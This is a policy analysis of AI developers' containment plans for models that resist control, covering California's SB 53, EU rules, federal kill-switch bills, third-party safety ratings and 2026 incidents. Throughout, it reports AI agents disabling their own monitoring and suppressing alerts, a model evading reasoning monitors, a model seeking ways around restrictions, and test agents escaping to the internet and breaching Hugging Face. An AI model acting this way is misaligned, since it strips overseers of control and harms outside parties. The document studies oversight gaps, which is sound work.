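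Mowshowitz also reports that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when it has an incentive to, although it then performs worse on hard tasks. Google's framework names only this monitoring as a safeguard for internal use that would otherwise be too risky. Because the monitoring may fail, Google's promise to apply safeguards is less reassuring, and Google would have to show that its other measures compensate.

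### Does unsettled science justify the gaps?

Google's defence for not promising more is that the science of assessing AI risk is still developing, that its judgements will often be partly subjective, and that it cannot always anticipate which safeguards future models will need. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, makes a similar point in an essay quoted in Mowshowitz's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, writing of "unknown issues that will only become clearer over time".

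Critics say research plans are being offered instead of commitments. That was a fair description of the misalignment provisions in early 2025, when they were exploratory and Google DeepMind (2025) presented its framework as outlining potential areas for further research. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes a related complaint about Hassabis's essay, which proposes a standards body to evaluate models but, he says, has "no plan for what to do once they are" found dangerous. Mowshowitz thinks the three leading laboratories have so far made reasonable decisions in practice. But his claim that "no one is willing to commit to anything" goes too far for Google, whose framework already committed it to approval before release and before high-risk internal use.

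Google has separately published the AI Control Roadmap, a plan for future controls on its internal agents, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees*.

Scientific uncertainty is a good reason for some of the omissions. Nobody has a reliable measure of stealth, and a fixed list of safeguards might be out of date within a year. But Google doesn't need better science to name the person who can take an agent offline, or to decide whether an agent keeps working while staff look for its missing logs. OpenAI's 30-minute rule shows that a developer can write such an instruction now. A company that can't predict how its models will behave has more reason to write one, because it is more likely to need a default response to unexpected behaviour.

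## What does the law require developers to disclose?

California requires large developers to describe how they respond to serious incidents and how they manage models that evade oversight inside the company. The state can fine a developer that doesn't do what it described. Under the European Union's rules, developers give a regulator more detail than they give the public. Neither California's law nor the EU's rules require a developer to publish a containment plan, and in both places the developer decides what it would do with a model that resisted control.

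### What a framework must cover under SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. The text archived in AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Only large frontier developers, those whose revenue combined with their affiliates' exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, have to publish a framework. A frontier developer below that threshold must report serious incidents but doesn't have to publish a framework, however capable its model is.

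The framework has to address catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of property loss or damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The law therefore covers loss of control only where it could contribute to harm on that scale.

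A large developer must describe how it "approaches" ten topics. Five of them matter most for a model that resists control:

- setting thresholds for dangerous abilities and assessing models against them
- applying safeguards based on the results of those assessments
- reviewing those safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
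- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms"

The last two topics come closest to requiring a containment plan. A framework that ignored either would break the law. But the Act sets no minimum level of detail, so a developer could describe its approach just by promising to assemble a response team and contain the problem as necessary. OpenAI's published summary of its incident plan contains little more than that. California's attorney general could argue that such a summary is not detailed enough, because the Act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols". Even if a court agreed, the developer would still choose which protocols to adopt.

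The Act also lets a company change its rules under pressure. A developer that materially modifies its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. In the invented case, the chief executive could apparently rewrite the rule on Friday, put the agents back to work, and tell the public a month later. Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter, requiring the company to publish each new version by the day it takes effect.

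### What stays confidential

When a large developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and any involvement of outside evaluators. Deploying means making the model available to a third party, so the duty doesn't cover a model that only the company's own staff use.

When a developer uses a model internally, it instead sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. California exempts these summaries from its public records law, so the state may know much more than the public about a risky coding agent.

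Developers may also redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A developer could plausibly redact the exact triggers in a containment plan, arguing that an attacker or a model might exploit them, but readers would normally know that it had withheld something.

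### Which incidents a developer must report

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, changes them or removes them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

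The law's fourth category of incident, the one most relevant to a model caught resisting control, requires no harm. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the law as covering only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which fits only the first three categories.

The developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

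The agent in the invented case meets part of the fourth definition, because it switched off its developer's monitoring outside of a test. But the company would have to report the incident only if the agent had used deception and its conduct demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. The engineer can't establish either on the first afternoon. The 15 days run from discovery, so a company that spent a month deciding whether the agent had been deceptive could argue that they had not yet begun.

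According to a lawsuit described in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents it used internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. Whether such conduct is a critical safety incident depends on the same two conditions. It is also doubtful that the Hugging Face breach qualifies. CalMatters reported that in September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hackings. His request suggests that he didn't think the existing categories were adequate.

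Incident reports are also exempt from the public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of them, with the information anonymised and aggregated. The summary will probably show how often developers report such incidents, but not how any named company restricted its model.

### The penalty for breaking one's own framework

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to follow its framework, publish a required document or report an incident, or if it makes a materially false statement about compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a company just above the revenue threshold, one maximum fine would be about 0.2% of annual revenue. The Act doesn't specify how to count violations, so if forty agents keep running for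 two days against the company's own rule, that might count as one violation or many.

The law makes published promises enforceable, which the Seoul commitments were not, but it also makes specific promises legally riskier than vague ones. A developer that promised to suspend an agent within 30 minutes could break the law by taking an hour, while it would be much harder to show that a developer had broken a promise to respond "appropriately".

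Enforcement also depends on the state learning of violations. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and predicts that the state will rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's text largely supports this criticism, since it creates reporting duties but no routine inspections.

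The whistleblower rules fill some of the gap. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general or a federal authority that the developer has broken the Act, and a large developer must provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns. But employees are covered only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who found the missing logs works on a coding team, so she may not qualify. If she doesn't, she would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which the Act leaves intact.

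On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he wants penalties of $2,500 per violation and an order forcing OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Such an order would impose particular safeguards, which SB 53 doesn't do. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified.

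### Carnegie's study of how California is implementing the law

*Trust but Verify*, a study of SB 53's implementation by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November 2026, describes the law as a bargain. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check the companies' claims. The aim is to produce evidence for later rules, because a detailed law written now might entrench the wrong policies and a long delay might leave the public unprotected.

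A year after the law passed, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still treat some basic design choices as open, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident information. They regard the law as a critical first step, but conclude that California will need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

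The level of detail matters most for containment. If California comes to expect detailed frameworks, the duty to describe a response to critical incidents could come close to requiring a containment plan. If it accepts general descriptions, developers have little legal reason to offer more. The study also partly supports ARI's complaint, since the state can't verify much until it builds up the means to do so.

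Three people involved in the study joined organisations with a stake in the outcome after finishing their work on it. One writer is now at Anthropic, another is at California's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

### The European Union's code and its enforcement

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties. Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* explains that signing the code is voluntary, but the duties are legally binding. OpenAI and most of its major rivals have signed.

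METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that maps the Code's requirements onto the policy of an imaginary developer. METR cautions that the template may not comply fully, but it gives a good idea of what signatories must write. Under the template, a developer always assesses four risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The template defines loss of control much as Microsoft, xAI and OpenAI do, and lists deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals among the possible causes.

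Under the template, the developer defines levels of risk for each of the four, describes the safeguards needed at each level, and explains how it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That probably explains why OpenAI's legal document has three tiers for loss of control, while its older Preparedness Framework has none. But the Code requires only a "high-level description" of the developer's processes and measures, and METR notes that it doesn't prescribe the template's tiers or safeguards. A developer could comply by explaining when it would consider a model too risky to use, without saying how staff would take a misbehaving model out of service.

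Before a model goes on the market, the developer sends a model report with its risk assessment and safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The developer updates the report when the risks change materially, and tells the authorities about serious incidents within deadlines that depend on severity. The developer publishes only summaries of the framework and the model reports, and only "as necessary", so the public might see little or nothing of a detailed plan for restraining a model that the AI Office has read.

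The EU rules require developers to assess systemic risk throughout a model's life, which begins with the main training run, according to the Commission guidelines quoted by METR. But the full report is due when the model goes on the market, so a company could use a coding agent internally for months before submitting one.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, it can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a systemic risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much stronger than California's, but recalling a model from the market does little about an agent used only inside the company.

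### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, it covers transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

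Illinois goes further by requiring audits from 2028, which would address the lack of verification that ARI criticises in California. How much the audits can achieve depends on the standard that auditors apply. If they check a developer only against its own framework, they may discover that staff ignored a promised shutdown procedure, but they can't fault the developer for never promising one.

AEI's argument for flexibility is a good reason to keep technical controls out of a statute. It is a weaker reason for not naming who can suspend a model, as is Google's similar defence of its framework.

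### Washington's voluntary testing and the kill switch bills

The federal government has relied on voluntary cooperation. In June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House finalised a framework for testing these models by the start of August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or confirm that a company took part. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the tests covered resistance to control.

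US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. Companies would have 15 days to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day.

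The bill covers systems that a company offers to third parties, and incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". It might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack that preceded it, which began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. It would probably not cover the invented agent either, which also runs on an unreleased model. A developer could also keep the technical means to stop every agent without deciding in advance when to use them.

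Two other proposals would also give officials the power to stop a model or its development.

| Proposal | Status in late November 2026 | What developers would have to do | Who could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | House committee | Maintain the ability to stop or shut down covered systems | Department of Homeland Security |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Undergo audits and assessments | Commerce secretary, if a company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
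| California's recommendations | Need legislation | Develop verified containment protocols and demonstrate that they can shut models down | State officials |

The FRONTIER Act would have the federal government license independent assessors, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). As introduced, the bill would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would keep state laws that offer more protection.

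California's recommendations come closest to requiring a containment plan. Governor Newsom announced them, following his September order, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would have to develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models. Developers would also have 48 hours, instead of 15 days, to report critical safety incidents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

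California's proposed shutdown power is more specific than most companies' rules. Officials could act on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of loss of human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect immediately, though a developer could challenge it in court.

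The governor's announcement doesn't include a duty to publish the protocols, so California could require containment plans without readers of the frameworks learning anything more. A plan verified by an independent body would still be more reliable than an unchecked one, even if the public never saw it. The recommendations have no legal force, but legislators can introduce bills based on them from 7 December.

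## What do the published plans leave out?

No large developer has published a complete plan for a model caught resisting control. OpenAI comes closest, but it has not published what evidence it would require before putting a suspended agent back into use. Three organisations graded companies' public safety material between December 2025 and August 2026. Their methods and rankings differed, but none gave any company a high mark on this problem.

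### Guidelight's scores for containment plans

In August 2026, Guidelight rated Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI from 0 to 5 on six practices, using only public evidence. According to Inc. Russia, the practices include logging and monitoring AI systems that operate inside the company, stopping them after a series of detected violations, bringing in independent auditors, and keeping a containment plan.

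| Company | Score for containment plan (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 |
| Google | 2 |
| xAI | 1 |
| Anthropic | 0 |
| Meta | 0 |

The five companies average 1.2 on containment plans. A zero means only that Guidelight found no public evidence of a plan.

Overall averages can hide this gap. Anthropic scored 0 on containment planning and 3 on each of the other five practices, for an average of 2.50. OpenAI scored three 3s and three 2s, which also averages 2.50. A company's lowest score is more informative here than its average, because good logs can't make up for a missing containment plan. Going by these scores, Anthropic might well notice that an agent had switched off its own logging, but it has no published procedure for what staff should do next.

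One of Guidelight's founders holds equity in OpenAI, the company with the best containment score, and Guidelight's chief scientist, Steven Adler, used to work on safety at OpenAI. These ties are a possible conflict of interest, but readers can check the scores against public documents. Anthropic's score of zero is justified because version 3.4 of its policy contains no containment procedure. According to Inc. Russia, Guidelight also noted that Anthropic's August Risk Report doesn't mention restricting a model's deployment. Anthropic's early limits on Model 2 were a precaution, not a response to misconduct.

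OpenAI has published a summary of its incident plan and a rule on pausing within 30 minutes, so Guidelight's score of 3 seems fair, or perhaps slightly generous. Google's score of 2 is harder to explain from its framework, which has no provision for shutting a model down. Guidelight presumably gave Google credit for other material, such as its roadmap for controlling internal agents.

### SaferAI's 65 criteria

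In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, scored the twelve frameworks published by December 2025 against 65 criteria. It took its standard from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A company gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 50% for a moderately detailed treatment and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance.

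| What SaferAI scored | Median | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole framework | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| Having an executive in charge of risk | 0% | 75% (Anthropic) |
| Commitment to halt if safeguards fall short | 25% or lower | 50% (Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI) |
| Risk tolerance | Below 10% | 22% (Meta) |
| Measures against loss of control | 6% | 30% (OpenAI) |

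SaferAI looked for plans to develop measures against loss of control, evidence that those measures would work, and a statement of the assumptions they rest on. Nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. OpenAI scored highest, partly because it listed claims about a misaligned model. SaferAI gave the list half marks as evidence because the claims describe how a model should behave without setting a measurable standard.

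A risk tolerance is the most risk a company will accept, ideally stated as both a probability and a severity. For example, a company might accept no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people. None of the twelve companies published anything like this. OpenAI puts figures on severe harm but doesn't give the probability it would accept. xAI had a figure for misuse but not for loss of control. Without a tolerance, a company can call almost any remaining risk "acceptable", and outsiders have no figure to hold it to.

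SaferAI read only the frameworks. OpenAI published its 30-minute rule in a blog post, so the rule would have earned nothing even if it had existed at the time. The scores measure whether a company describes a process, not how good the process is, so a developer could score well for a threshold set far too high. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third overall with 24%, although that framework doesn't cover loss of control.

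Some of the scores are out of date. SaferAI graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and Meta's 2025 framework, and both companies have since dropped or weakened the pledges that earned them scores of 50% on halting. Meta, Microsoft and xAI have also added material on loss of control that might raise their scores.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a questionnaire, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F, each in the domains closest to their expertise. The Institute averaged their grades but kept the individual ones confidential.

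The existential safety domain relates most closely to loss of control. Its four indicators are a company's strategy for extreme risks, its monitoring and control of models used internally, its own safety research, and its support for outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI received D+ and Google DeepMind received D. Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The Institute's summary gives C- as the highest grade, but the highest in its table is D+.

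Even these grades may overstate how well the top three could contain a model. The reviewers found that they had "no explicit safety strategy" and ranked them above the rest for their research and their support for outside researchers, neither of which would help an engineer stop an agent. One reviewer objected to relying on research into models' inner workings because "detection is not prevention". The same objection applies to monitoring if nobody has decided what to do after an alert.

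The leaders' grades have risen only slightly since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which no company scored above D for existential safety. The panel has gained a member since then, so the rise may partly reflect who was grading. For that edition, the institute's *Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) recorded "No public control plan found" for both Anthropic and OpenAI. A control plan is broader than a containment plan, but Guidelight found the same gap at Anthropic nine months later.

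The Institute relies mainly on public information and admits that it often can't tell a company with a poor strategy from one that discloses little. It also has its own policy views, and one of its indicators in another domain is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. The July edition predates the Hugging Face attack and the rules that OpenAI wrote afterwards. Its most noticed finding, covered in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), was that four leading developers had weakened their pledges to pause.

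Anthropic ranked first overall in both SaferAI's and the Institute's assessments but scored zero on Guidelight's containment measure. The two broader assessments give credit for testing, governance and documentation, where Anthropic is relatively strong. The Institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence when grading frameworks, so the agreement between their rankings is weaker evidence than it appears.

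### What outsiders still can't find out

Most published triggers depend on what a model can do. SaferAI found that eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds, and that many used undefined phrases such as "meaningful uplift". Better numerical thresholds would not help the engineer in the invented case, because her problem is something the agent did. Of the five companies Guidelight rated, only OpenAI and xAI appear to have published an event that can lead to a restriction. OpenAI's is a top-priority alert, and xAI's is a critical incident or imminent threat. She could not tell from either description whether three hours of missing logs qualify.

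The published plans are clearer about who decides on a launch than about who acts in an emergency. The Future of Life Institute says it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the approval of senior executives. Its reviewers also found that xAI had no defined decision-making authority, and that Meta's framework gave the board no power over deployment. Even if the companies fully addressed these criticisms, their plans might not identify who can suspend an agent within minutes of an alert. A board can't respond that quickly, although it can review a launch over several weeks.

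The conditions for restarting a model are the least developed part of the published plans. xAI would keep a system off until it had a more targeted response, and none of the other companies Guidelight rated has published even that much. Guidelight's definition of a containment plan also covers only switching a model off, not switching it back on. A company could therefore publish a plan that met the definition and still return its agents to work after a brief conversation.

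Recent calls for an industry-wide pause have a similar gap. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development if their rivals stop too. The Future of Life Institute notes that these proposals don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would judge.

Internal deployment is also hard for outsiders to observe. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute how its external testing relates to internal use. It said that outside testers had finished only "after some period of broad internal use". Since November, OpenAI has required a safety review before internal use, which could catch problems earlier, but it has not promised that outsiders will take part.

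Alan Chan and Sam Manning, research fellows who have written a paper with senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, say that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Outsiders can't tell how common this is, because frameworks rarely specify which safeguards a model must have while staff are using it.

An independent audit could answer some of these questions without making every detail public. But SaferAI gave seven of the twelve companies a score of 0% for involving auditors, even internal ones. An audit would also reassure the public much less if the company could edit the result, and all twelve scored 0% for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

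### How the companies replied

Inc. Russia reports how Google, Meta and OpenAI responded to Guidelight's findings. A Google spokesperson said the assessment did not reflect all of the company's safety measures, but did not answer when asked whether Google had an unpublished containment plan. Meta declined to say whether it had one and pointed to its existing system for assessing AI risks. OpenAI said it had a process for restricting a model or taking it offline, and had used that process.

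Google's reply may well be true, since any large company has security procedures it doesn't publish. But confirming that a containment plan existed would have told an attacker almost nothing. Meta's reply doesn't address the question, because a risk assessment establishes how dangerous a model might be, while a containment plan covers what staff do after it misbehaves. OpenAI's reply is the most useful because it describes a working process. It would be more useful if it also named the role that can start the process and the conditions for ending a restriction.

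Adler said he was surprised by how little the companies disclose about how they would respond to a serious loss of control. They may be keeping good plans private, or they may not have finished them. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, which relays Axios reporting based on more than two dozen sources, somewhat supports the second explanation. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were still looking for ways to contain increasingly capable unreleased models. One researcher expected models smarter than their makers to be able to "trick us successfully", and many existing methods to stop working then.

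### The legal risk of a precise promise

Lily Li, a privacy and AI lawyer who founded the firm Metaverse Law, told reporters that companies have legal as well as competitive reasons to withhold their full containment policies. If a company makes a very specific public promise and breaks it, someone may sue it for false advertising, in addition to any fines under SB 53.

This drawback is greatest for the companies that disclose most. A general warning is safer for a company than a promise, because it generally makes it harder for investors to complain later that they weren't told. Anthropic, for example, listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors in the prospectus for its stock market listing, according to Tom's Hardware.

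SaferAI accepts that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, but argues that frameworks are supposed to provide this accountability. The public has good reason to agree, though the argument won't persuade a company's lawyers to accept more liability. Vague commitments don't fully protect a company, however. Press accounts say California's suit against OpenAI is about the Hugging Face attack itself, so a developer can be sued without having broken a precise containment promise.

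Careful drafting can reduce the risk. A developer could promise to suspend any agent that disables its own monitoring, unless a named officer approves an exception in writing. It could also promise to publish the number of exceptions each year. Staff could then make an exception in an unusual case without breaking the promise, and a sudden rise in the published number would be a warning sign.

### The case for secrecy

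The security argument for withholding details has some force. Attackers who knew exactly which events set off an alarm could try to avoid triggering it, and a misaligned model might do the same if it came across the published plan in its training data or online. The Seoul commitments and California's law both allow companies to withhold details for reasons like these.

But the argument applies to only part of a plan. Anyone could guess that a developer would suspend an agent for disabling its logs, so publishing that rule reveals little. The exact settings of the monitoring system are much more sensitive. Banks similarly tell customers that they freeze accounts after suspicious payments, but they don't publish the formula for what looks suspicious.

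Keeping a plan off the public internet may not hide it from the model it is meant to restrict. An internal coding agent may be able to read the company's code and messages, and perhaps the plan itself. If a developer believes that secrecy is essential, it has to keep the sensitive details from its own agents as well as the public. Publishing which role is in charge would not affect whether those details stay secret.

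Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding details. A rival would gain little advantage from knowing who can take an agent offline, and if it copied a good procedure, everyone would be safer. SaferAI estimates that a company copying all its peers' best practices would score 54%, three times the median, but it could do this only because those peers put their practices in writing. Smaller developers probably lose most when larger organisations keep their rules private. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that some are already unhappy with the US government for doing so.

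A company might also fear that a half-finished plan would look careless. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends early commitments that are vague and poorly justified. He compares them to the first version of a product, which a company releases, tests and improves. He argues that waiting for mature research could take decades, and that critics would do better to ask how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they list and resolve open questions.

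This is a fair objection to judging AI developers by the standards of nuclear power, and SaferAI itself says that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But Karnofsky's argument is a reason to publish a rough containment plan rather than none, because outsiders can't help improve a plan they haven't seen. Immaturity also seems to explain some of the gaps SaferAI found better than others. A company that adopted all the best published governance practices would score 75%, while the median score is 20%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying their peers. They have much less to copy on measures against loss of control, where the best company scored only 30%.

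### What a developer could publish safely

A developer could publish most of a containment plan and withhold the parts that would help someone evade it.

| Part of the plan | Could be public | Better kept private |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Types of conduct that lead to a restriction, such as disabling monitoring | Detection methods and alert settings |
| Decision | The role in charge, a deputy and a time limit | Names and contact details |
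| Restriction | The order of steps, and whether they apply to other copies of the model | The technical means of carrying them out |
| Restart | The type of evidence required, and who must approve it | The test tasks |
| Override | Who can grant one, on what grounds, and when the company must disclose it | Details that reveal a security weakness |
| Internal use | Which safeguards must be running before staff use a model | How the systems are configured |

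The engineer in the invented case could answer most of her questions from the public column. She would know that the disabled logging was enough to act on, whom to call, and whether the other forty copies also had to stop. The agent would learn very little from the column that would help it avoid detection.

The private column still needs checking, because a company could fill the public one with reassuring text without having a real plan. An auditor or regulator could read the full plan, confirm that the named people know their roles, and watch a drill. The developer could then publish the results, including how long staff took to stop every copy of the model and what went wrong. OpenAI has already published one such figure, 35 seconds to stop research jobs, but a drill would also measure how long people take to decide.

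## What did developers do when models escaped their limits in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped tests and training after their models broke limits in 2026, and OpenAI also stopped some internal use. Their published plans rarely specified what to stop or when to start again. Both companies mostly worked this out during the incidents and published rules afterwards.

### OpenAI's pause before July

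Before the incidents that made the news, OpenAI paused its staff's access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model had kept looking for ways around its restrictions where earlier models would have given up, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). The post doesn't give a date for the pause, but staff had regained limited access several weeks before it was published.

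OpenAI says that for this restart, staff turned the model's misconduct into new tests, trained it to remember its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. They then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than the earlier ones had, and OpenAI judged the actions they missed to be low in severity.

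That is close to the restart test in the invented case. But OpenAI gives no figures for the replay, and its idea of low severity is debatable, since in one of the misses the model tried and failed to get into other employees' computing environments. When the monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether the model may continue, and that user may be the person most eager to see the work finished.

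### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, shows that the company missed two earlier chances to act. In late May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled the next warning didn't recognize the significance of what the team had seen. That warning, an outage, led OpenAI to open a security incident on 5 July. Staff fixed the weaknesses they knew about, rebuilt the affected service by 8 July and restarted the tests. Agents regained internet access the same day and were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July.

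OpenAI says that when it restarted the tests, it did not yet understand what the earlier events meant for containment. A rule against restarting them until someone had explained the agents' behaviour might well have prevented the breach, but only if staff had recognised the outage as a case of model misconduct. They seem to have treated it mainly as a security fault.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack the next day, notified Hugging Face, and told the public on 21 July, two days after the alert but about eight weeks after the first sign of trouble.

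The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, gives a different sequence. It alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. The allegation is not a finding, but the difference in sequence bears on whether OpenAI's own detection worked at all.

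Once OpenAI had made the connection, it restricted far more than the test. It quarantined the parameters of the internal model mainly responsible. It also paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with possible internet access, according to its post of 18 August. Staff restored a more limited way to run code "fairly quickly" and then decided workload by workload what could resume. Some workloads were still waiting for upgrades in late August. These restrictions would also have stopped the other forty copies in the invented case.

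OpenAI admits that weak escalation contributed to the incident and says it is writing clearer rules on when to escalate, which teams must respond, and "who can stop a run or approve restarting it". OpenAI already had an incident response plan in July, but the plan evidently did not settle these questions well enough in practice.

OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to help the system spot this kind of behaviour.

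### The training pause and the largest run

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It did not say when the pause began. Fortune described it as the first time the company had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them by attacking them, and extend its monitoring.

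OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It wanted to train and test at a smaller scale first, to check its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models were aligned. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra* (2026). The August post lists the kinds of evidence OpenAI wanted but not how much would be enough, so outsiders could not judge in advance whether ten more days was a long or short wait.

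Much of the Astra work that OpenAI had paused on 7 August was still waiting for more secure environments. Staff moved safety and alignment work first, which was sensible because a company needs that research to restart its other work safely.

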